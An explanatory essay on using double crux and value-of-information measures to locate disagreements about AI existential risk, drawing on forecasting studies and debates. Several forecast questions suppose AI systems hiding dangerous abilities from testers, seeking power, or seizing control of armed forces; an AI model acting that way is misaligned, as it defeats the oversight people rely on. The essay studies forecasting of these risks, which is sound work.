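A colleague can tell from Leah's table which line to dispute, but not whether winning would bring the two of them closer to agreement. The colleague might persuade her to give up the 40% and then notice that their own view depends on something she never wrote down.

Double crux is a procedure for finding a disagreement that matters to both people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it and taught it to participants. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, begins with what goes wrong in ordinary arguments. People who want to win have a reason to hide what their view depends on. They may bury the claim that matters in a list of eleven supporting points and let their opponent waste time on the others. Two people who would rather find out who is right can tell each other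 where to look. Sabien gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference of degree, as when one person gives a claim 60% and the other 90%.
2. Operationalise it, by defining the terms and choosing specific cases. Questions about what to do are usually easier than questions about what is better.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists the claims that would change their mind, and they compare lists.
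4. Imagine the double crux turning out each way, and notice any reluctance to accept what would follow.
5. Repeat, going deeper each time, ideally until they reach something they can look up or test.

Two people have found a crux when they accept the same if-then statements. For example, two parents arguing about school uniforms have found one once they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now know to look for evidence on that question.

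### A conversation about warning signs

Nadia and Owen are hypothetical colleagues who disagree about the probability of the event in Leah's summary, human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI by 2050. Nadia puts it at 30% and Owen at 4%.

Owen writes that he would worry more if one company got far ahead of the rest, or if dangerous behaviour stayed hidden until it was too late to stop. Nadia would worry less if progress stalled, or if dangerous behaviour appeared early, in incidents that people could survive. Both answers depend partly on whether people would notice the danger in time, so Owen and Nadia discuss that first.

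Nadia first tries to state Owen's view. "You think the companies test their systems so carefully that they'll catch anything dangerous."

"No, I think their tests are poor," says Owen. "But AI improves a bit at a time. The first system that tries to grab power will be bad at it, and we'll all read about it in the news."

If Nadia had relied on her own version of Owen's view, she could have spent an hour criticising the tests while Owen agreed with her. Restating the other person's view until they accept the restatement catches such mistakes early. This can take several attempts, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

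Owen then asks Nadia to imagine that the danger does show itself early. Would she really change her mind?

She thinks about it. "Not much. I'd go down to 25%. The companies would apologise and carry on, because their competitors would."

The claim on her list had sounded like her reason for worrying, but it wasn't. In an entry on cruxes for the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo uses Yudkowsky's term "true rejection" for the objection that actually makes a person reject a view. People often raise a different objection, and they would still reject the view if someone fully answered it.

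Owen had assumed that people would act on a warning, so he hadn't listed it. They try a new claim, that the danger will become apparent in time and that people will stop using such systems until somebody fixes them.

| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Headline probability | 30% | 4% |
| Credence that the danger shows itself in time | 40% | 90% |
| Headline if it does | 25% | 2% |
| Headline if it doesn't | 33% | 22% |
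| Credence that it shows itself in time and people act | 8% | 81% |
| Headline if both happen | 5% | 0.5% |
| Headline if either fails | 32% | 19% |

Whether the danger becomes visible is a crux only for Owen. Nadia and Owen share a double crux in whether it becomes visible and people act, because the answer could move Nadia from 30% to 5% or Owen from 4% to 19%.

They can't wait until 2050 to settle it, so they look for a question that could be answered sooner. They choose this one: if an AI system causes more than $100 million of damage against its developer's wishes before the end of 2028, will the developer withdraw it within a week and keep it offline until outside inspectors approve its return? Nadia says 15% and Owen says 80%.

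### What people list

In a public thread called *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, readers named the uncertainties that could shift their probability of an existential catastrophe. To count as a crux, a claim had to have between a 5% and 95% chance of being true, and learning the answer had to shift the person's estimate by at least 5%. If that means five percentage points, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't have a crux. Learning that a claim with a 5% chance of being true is in fact true could raise their estimate to at most 2%, because 5% of 2% is already 0.1%.

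The thread's opening examples include when human-level AI will arrive, how quickly it would then become vastly superhuman, whether it could defeat humanity if it tried, and whether it would give attackers an advantage over defenders in biological or nuclear weapons. Another, close to Nadia's crux, is whether the world could agree to pause AI development after a clear enough signal, and whether that signal would come in time.

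One reader answered with six claims and a credence for each. They were 95% sure that nobody has a good way to stop people from turning freely downloadable models into dangerous agents. If somebody found one, the reader's p(doom) would drop by at least half. The reader was 75% sure that there are no good plans for a period when very capable systems are widely available, and being wrong about that would also lower their p(doom) a lot. Both claims meet the thread's definition of a crux, but the reader expects to be right about them, so the claims are unlikely to change their mind.

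Most of the other entries are harder to use. "How well RL alignment will generalize" (whether good behaviour learned through rewards will carry over to new situations) is a research topic, and two people could argue for years about whether anyone had settled it. Another reader asked how much better GPT-5 would be than GPT-4. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, but the reader hadn't said how large an improvement would change their view, or how much their view would change.

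Some entries concern what p(doom) means. One reader suspected that many low figures come from people who consider only the first few years after human-level AI arrives. If so, agreeing on a time frame would remove part of the disagreement before anyone looked for a crux.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on a mathematics contest

Yudkowsky has argued for years about how suddenly AI will transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution. In November 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects along the way, while Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely.

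Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named events he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after humanity had dealt with the danger from AI. So Yudkowsky's version of Christiano's view implied things Christiano didn't believe. Christiano was willing to bet on very fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky might not have been able to collect any winnings until just before the end of the world.

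They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level by the 2025 contest at just under 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% and didn't raise the figure when he had the chance, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Willison notes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International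 Math Olympiad* resolved yes on 9 December, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky first gave his 16% for a public challenge whose rules required the developers to release the AI openly before the contest. When he noticed this, he changed his forecast to cover only whether the technical capability would exist. He would probably have lost under the original rule.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. To see how much this should change an observer's mind, suppose each forecast follows from its author's general view of AI progress. The rule for updating on the result is then

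new odds = old odds × 16% / 8% = old odds × 2

where the odds are those of Yudkowsky's view being right instead of Christiano's. Someone who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, which raises the probability of Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67%. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of Christiano should still favour him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the multiplier would have been 84% / 92%, or 0.91, and the person who started at even odds would have moved only to 48%.

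Christiano expressed the same thing in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit if none did. Christiano wished they had more bets. Ten independent one-bit wins would have multiplied the odds by 1,024.

Even doubling the odds is probably too much. Neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Someone could share his view that AI progresses gradually and still think an AI had a 15% chance of gold. For that person the multiplier would be 16% / 15%, which would barely change the odds. One reader suggested multiplying the odds by only 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

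He had also written in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would move somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. The AI seems to have missed the hardest problem, since Epoch AI describes the one left unsolved as much harder than anything an AI had solved before. The other five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, so Epoch AI thinks the medals revealed little about progress. When the result came in, a reader of Christiano's post admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

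### When opponents agree about the next few years

Two camps tried a similar search in July 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors on *AI 2027* expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

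*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, lists eleven points on which its authors agree. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every standard test that leading companies were using in 2025. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up AI research.

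Their most useful agreement is an if-then statement of the kind Sabien recommends. It concerns "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations. They all accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree about whether that will happen. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

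They also disagree about how much test scores reveal about real work, and whether people could control strong AGI without solving alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to prevent such a speedup, though they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself this way. Whether this speedup will happen looks like a double crux, but a decisive answer might come too late to prepare. The two camps are working on measurements that would distinguish their views earlier.

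Better test scores can't do this, because both camps already expected them. The disagreement about what to do has continued too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group including Kokotajlo called for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040.

A question with a near deadline therefore often doesn't closely match the real dispute. Nadia and Owen's question has this problem too, because a company that withdraws a product after $100 million of damage might not do so if a rival were about to overtake it. Before relying on the question, they should each say how much either answer would change their headline probability, and choose another question if it would hardly change.

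### Views without a crux

Some people have no crux because several independent reasons support their belief. Suppose Hana starts at even odds on a claim and has six independent reasons to believe it, each of which doubles the odds. Her odds are then 64 to 1, so her credence is about 98%. If somebody refutes one of the reasons, her odds fall to 32 to 1 and her credence to about 97%. She can reasonably stay confident because the other five reasons still stand.

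One reply is that a crux can combine several claims. *Training regime day 9 double crux* gives the example of someone who thinks the sky is yellow because two historians wrote that it was, though neither alone would have convinced them. *A taxonomy of cruxes* also allows such combinations. This works well for two historians, but Hana's combined crux would have six parts, and no single test could settle it. She and her opponent might do better to discuss the weightiest reasons one at a time and accept small changes of mind, even if some reasons matter to only one of them.

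The reasons may still share an assumption, which is worth checking. If all six relied on AI systems being unable to tell a test from real use, the reasons wouldn't be independent, and that assumption would be Hana's crux even though she didn't list it.

### Whether people know their own cruxes

Double crux relies on people knowing what would change their minds. Nadia was at first wrong about what would change hers, and Robins's biggest crux, how far to trust superforecasters, wasn't among his eleven claims.

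An experiment on language models suggests that naming cruxes in advance can be difficult. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times and each of 15 other events about 30 times. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked a model to predict these questions beforehand. Its predictions matched the actual questions less often than a random shuffle would have.

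This isn't direct evidence about people, and the definition of a crux explains some of the mismatch. One event was Frontier Airlines going bankrupt. If all 30 forecasts were based on the airline having enough cash, cash would not count as a crux, because the forecasts didn't differ on it. Yet news that the airline had run out of money would presumably change every forecast. People can also have cruxes like this, beliefs so settled that they never think to question them.

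People may also try to reason out an answer that none of them knows enough to find. A reader of Sabien's chapter describes trying with several others to double crux a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them knew any medicine. They would have learned more from a textbook. Two people who have never studied how AI systems behave in tests may likewise agree on a crux quickly but have no idea which answer is right.

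### Does it work?

There is little evidence on whether double crux works. Sabien reports some preliminary success but says the technique "has yet to receive formal study". According to *Training regime day 9 double crux*, CFAR instructors said they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. But these instructors knew the method unusually well, and finding a double crux doesn't show that either person's beliefs became more accurate.

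A more controlled comparison also used AI models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models expert-level exam questions on which one model had the right answer and the other a wrong one. A weaker model then judged which answer was right. The judge was right 49.2% of the time when the pair debated, which is about chance, and 62.1% of the time when the pair worked together to find the crux of their disagreement.

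That is a substantial improvement, but the cooperating models could also change their answers, while the debating models had to defend theirs to the end. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking for a crux and how much from being free to concede. The exam questions also had known answers, unlike the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A joint study by AI sceptics and worried experts comes closer to testing the method on that question, with people instead of models.

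## Measuring how much a question would change minds

Nadia and Owen found a claim that matters to both of them, but they can't tell whether it matters more than the next one they might think of. To compare candidate cruxes, each person needs to give three numbers for each claim: how likely it is to be true, their headline probability if it is true, and their headline probability if it is false.

For their double crux, that the danger shows itself in time and people act on it, Nadia's numbers were 8%, 5% and 32%. Weighted by those odds, her two forecasts have to average back to today's, as Ann's and Ben's did:

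0.08 × 5% + 0.92 × 32% ≈ 30%

In general, if c is the crux and U is the catastrophe,

P(U) = P(c) × P(U given c) + P(not c) × P(U given not c)

Had Nadia said 40% instead of 32%, the average would have been 37%, and she would have had to change one of her numbers.

### Expecting to become more worried

Many people grew more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says this makes sense for anyone who hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly. But people who already expect much better AI, and who know that seeing it would frighten them, have no reason to wait until they see it to become more worried.

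His example dates from when GPT-6 was still in the future. Suppose you gave an 80% chance that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". You would put the probability of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Your probability of doom should already have been

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone in this position might still have answered "10%", because a machine that doesn't exist yet feels abstract. Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake. In 2021 he gave a probability of 65% to APS systems and 5% to catastrophe, which implies that if he learned such systems had arrived, he would put the risk at only about 8%. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided 5% was too low.

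The same rule limits how much anyone can expect their credence to change. There should never be more than a one-in-ten chance that your credence will become ten times as high, or more than an even chance that it will double. Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the risk at one in five million, so he should be at least 99.99% sure that he will never see evidence that raises his estimate above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should think there is less than a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

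You can still predict which way your estimate will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are drifting down a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average to your current 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably survivable could reasonably expect to grow slightly more worried as it approaches, but not to go from 8% to 50%.

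All this assumes you trust your future judgement. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more evidence by then.

### The value of information

Ingrid and Felix are two hypothetical forecasters, one worried about AI and one sceptical. They consider whether a leading company will discover by the end of 2030 that one of its AI systems has been hiding dangerous abilities from testers.

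| | Ingrid | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe today | 20% | 0.1% |
| Credence that a company makes the discovery | 30% | 10% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does | 40% | 0.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 11.4% | 0.056% |

Both sets of numbers average back to today's forecast. The simplest way to score the question would be to calculate how many percentage points each person expects their forecast to move. Ingrid expects hers to move by 12 points on average, and Felix expects his to move by 0.08. On that scale the question hardly matters to Felix, even though the discovery would make him five times as worried.

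Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use a measure based on the logarithmic score instead. This score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The value of information, or VOI, is how much a forecaster expects their score on the main question to improve if they learn the answer to the crux. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

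KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here q is the old forecast and p is the new one. VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c), P(U))

For Ingrid, with logarithms to base ten, the divergence is 0.0454 if the company makes the discovery and 0.0114 if it doesn't:

VOI = 0.3 × 0.0454 + 0.7 × 0.0114 ≈ 0.0216

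Felix's VOI is about 0.00022, a hundredth of hers. Much of that difference arises because Felix is already almost certain that there will be no catastrophe, so he has little left to learn. The institute corrects for this by dividing by the most that any information could be worth to the forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

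Share of maximum = VOI / Maximum VOI

The maximum is 0.217 for Ingrid and 0.0034 for Felix, so the question is worth about 10% of the maximum to her and 6.5% to him. By this measure, it is informative for both of them. The base of the logarithms doesn't affect these percentages.

Rosenberg and colleagues give examples of a share of 5% to 10%. A worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25% gives a crux a one-in-five chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% also gives a crux a one-in-five chance, and would go up to 3.37% if it happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't.

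These figures measure only how much beliefs would change. In decision analysis, "value of information" usually means how much an answer is expected to improve a choice, which is what a funder needs to know.

### Whether the answer would bring two people closer

Ingrid and Felix are 19.9 percentage points apart today. If the company makes the discovery, Ingrid goes to 40% and Felix to 0.5%, and the gap widens to 39.5 points. If it doesn't, the gap narrows to 11.4 points. The average depends on whose odds you use:

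On Ingrid's odds: 0.3 × 39.5 + 0.7 × 11.4 ≈ 19.8 points

On Felix's odds: 0.1 × 39.5 + 0.9 × 11.4 ≈ 14.2 points

Ingrid expects the question to leave her and Felix about as far apart as they are now, even though it would teach them both a good deal. This is because neither can expect their own forecast to change on average, so each expects any convergence to come from the other. Felix thinks the discovery is unlikely, so he expects Ingrid's forecast to fall to an average of 14.3%. Ingrid expects Felix's forecast to rise only from 0.1% to 0.19%, which barely narrows the gap.

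If they both gave the discovery the same probability, neither would expect the other to move on average. The expected gap would stay at 19.9 points however informative the question was, as long as Ingrid remained the more worried. This is why a double crux has to be something two people disagree about. If the sceptic thought the alarming event more likely, they could both expect the answer to widen the gap.

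The institute's measure of convergence is the value of discrimination, or VOD. It starts by measuring the disagreement between two forecasts, a and b, in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD is the disagreement today minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

VOD = D today − [P(c) × D if c + P(not c) × D if not c]

Since the two people give different values for P(c), the formula uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. For Ingrid and Felix this is

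√((0.3 / 0.7) × (0.1 / 0.9)) ≈ 0.218

0.218 / 1.218 ≈ 18%

Their disagreement by this measure is 0.477 today. It would be 0.838 after a discovery and 0.269 without one:

VOD = 0.477 − (0.18 × 0.838 + 0.82 × 0.269) ≈ 0.106

This is 22% of their present disagreement. A positive VOD makes the question a convergent crux in the institute's terms, and a negative one would make it divergent. But the 22% depends partly on using a probability of the discovery between Ingrid's and Felix's. Using Ingrid's 30% would reduce the figure to 8%, and using Felix's 10% would raise it to 32%. Anyone reporting a VOD should probably give all three figures.

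Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the formula with a much cleaner disagreement. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Alice puts the probability of doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. If AGI arrived, both would say 60%, so their disagreement would vanish. If it didn't, their disagreement would grow slightly, because Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would fall to 0.4%. The compromise probability that AGI arrives is 50%, and VOD is 0.52, about 40% of the initial disagreement of 1.28.

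### Interviewing experts for warning signs

People have to think of good questions before anyone can score them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get them from experts by building conditional trees, branching sets of questions in which each question is conditional on particular answers to the earlier ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this work.

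The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population to below 5,000. The interviewer then asked them to think of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and would make them much more worried. They chose the best one, filled in the details and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. From there they looked for a further warning sign by about 2050, and then another by about 2070. The institute promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

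Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, and the researchers suspect that their own technique encouraged this. They also regret not asking how likely each event was, because they couldn't calculate its value from the interview without that probability.

The researchers wanted a mix of opinions on the size and timing of the risk, but they found experts through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, so the researchers added three superforecasters, who all gave low estimates.

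A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with written criteria. One expert had suggested the development of an APS system, as Carlsmith defines it, so the team asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. The team also adjusted thresholds that made either answer too likely, because a question with a nearly certain answer has little value.

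To filter the questions, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The experts had less time, so five people who knew their views well, mostly colleagues of the researchers, tried to answer as the experts would. This worked badly. For the questions about 2030, the stand-ins' rankings tended to be the reverse of the experts', and a question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts. The filter also removed the question that the superforecasters later rated highest, which the researchers restored for a follow-up survey. There may well be better questions among the 62 that nobody examined for more than a minute.

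The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so only four to six experts rated each question. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

### Which questions scored highest

For comparison, the superforecasters also scored ten AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers chose mainly for how many people had answered them. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that result (p = 0.10).

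The table gives the average share of maximum VOI for a selection of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or work | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
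| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, spending on computing is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
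| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2030, AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 0.02% | 0.98% |

A question's popularity was a poor guide to its value. The Manifold question with the most participants, 1,023, was about AI-made films, and the superforecasters gave it a score of 0.00%. People may be curious about AI-made films without thinking they have anything to do with extinction. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. McCaslin and colleagues note that the platforms aren't trying to find informative questions, so a deliberate search ought to do better.

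The comparison also favoured the interview questions because most of them had passed a filter that partly reflected what these same superforecasters found informative, while the platform questions had been selected mainly for popularity. The experts rated only two platform questions, and they ranked the one about machines matching human intelligence third out of 13. The results therefore show that interviews plus filtering can produce questions that sceptical superforecasters find informative, but not that experts would prefer those questions to the ones already on the platforms.

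The superforecasters seemed to care most about visible harm, and the experts about alignment. Alignment and harm from AI each made up 20% of the topic labels the researchers gave the interview questions, compared with 12% and 7% for the platform questions.

The ranking within each group is much less certain. The question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life got its 3.55% score largely because of one superforecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters' scores average about 0.5% of the maximum. One person's strong opinion also raised the score of the question about a million deaths. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions differed significantly within either group. Since all the superforecasters were sceptics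 and all the experts were worried, nobody can tell whether the groups valued different questions because of their views on AI or because of their training.

For the experts, questions about 2040 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, while those about 2030 averaged only 0.63%, and this difference does look real (p = 0.043). If the experts are right, the most informative answers will come late, possibly too late to use.

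The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models or paid volunteers to do some of it.

### Where the scores mislead

Every score depends on conditional forecasts, which people find difficult. At first, the superforecasters and experts often broke the averaging rule by giving a crux and extinction together a higher probability than extinction alone. The survey flagged such answers and prompted people to revise them, which makes the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate. Little research exists on how accurate conditional forecasts are, and none of the interview questions about 2030 has reached its deadline. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people again once the answers are known, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

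Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events in the meantime may have alarmed them, or they may have thought harder about the scenarios. This is discouraging because only two of the 15 questions in the main and supplementary surveys would have made the superforecasters more than four times as worried on average.

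Scores for separate questions can't be added up. Suppose Ingrid also considers whether newspapers will report the company's discovery. If they would report it if and only if it happened, that question is also worth 10% of her maximum. But the two questions together are still worth 10%, because once she learns one answer she knows the other. Two questions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate scores. For example, an AI system that can design a deadly virus may be much more frightening if laboratories will make any virus a customer orders.

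The follow-up survey shows how large the error can be. It covered four of the superforecasters' most informative questions, about a million deaths, people shut out of ordinary life, power-seeking and dangerous pathogens. Taken separately, the four events would have multiplied the superforecasters' forecasts by averages of 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9. The product is about 1,400, which would turn a 0.25% risk of extinction into an impossible 350%. Seven superforecasters then made forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers. Their forecasts would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Part of the difference arises because a few extreme answers inflate the separate averages, but the events also overlap. Measuring the overlap requires a survey of the combinations, and each added question doubles their number.

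Rare events can score low even when they would settle the matter. Suppose Ingrid thinks an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing control of a country's armed forces by 2030, and that this would raise her probability from 20% to 99%. The question is worth only 0.3% of her maximum, a thirtieth of what the company's discovery is worth. That low score is right if she wants to know which question will probably teach her most, but it would be a bad reason for a government to stop watching for the event. Rarity lowers the score less for someone whose starting probability is very low, because only an unexpected event could raise it much. This is how an event with a 0.5% chance could be worth 25% of the maximum to one superforecaster.

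A conditional forecast can be mistaken for a claim about cause, and the researchers didn't ask interviewees to consider only causes. For example, the superforecasters would become slightly less worried on learning that no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this is because a world without aligned AGI in 2070 is probably a world without any AGI. A minister could misread the forecast as evidence that alignment research is dangerous.

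Warning shots raise the same problem. A reader of the team's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Conditional Trees* (Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had shut people out of ordinary life by 2030. Such an event would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. One of the researchers replied that very few experts had answered, and they may have doubted that this kind of harm would provoke a useful response. In the institute's other study, worried participants said that a series of deadly or costly AI disasters would make them less worried, mostly because people would react.

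A forecast that combines both effects is right for someone who wants to know how worried to be after the event. But a government can't learn from it whether preventing the event would lower the risk of extinction. For that, the institute proposes a separate round in which people forecast how much particular policies would reduce the risk.

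## What happened when sceptics and concerned experts looked for cruxes together

The experts in the conditional-tree interviews each worked alone with an interviewer, so nobody from the other side was there to question them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute instead ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024.

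### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to say more than 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the concerned participants also had good public forecasting records.

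The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which machines permanently ruled billions of people wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the study because they had come to think that kind of takeover was relatively more likely.

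The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts who study the risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Most of the remaining discussion took place on a private forum. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour each.

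The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
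| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Little of this modest convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and these three would probably have lowered their forecasts without taking part. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Their median rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly become more worried as a group.

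After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the two sides had never absorbed each other's arguments. The first of the study's four hypotheses was that better engagement would bring their views closer, but Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against it. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Sceptics could explain the concerned side's arguments that AI was advancing fast, that alignment was unsolved, and that companies had reasons to be careless.

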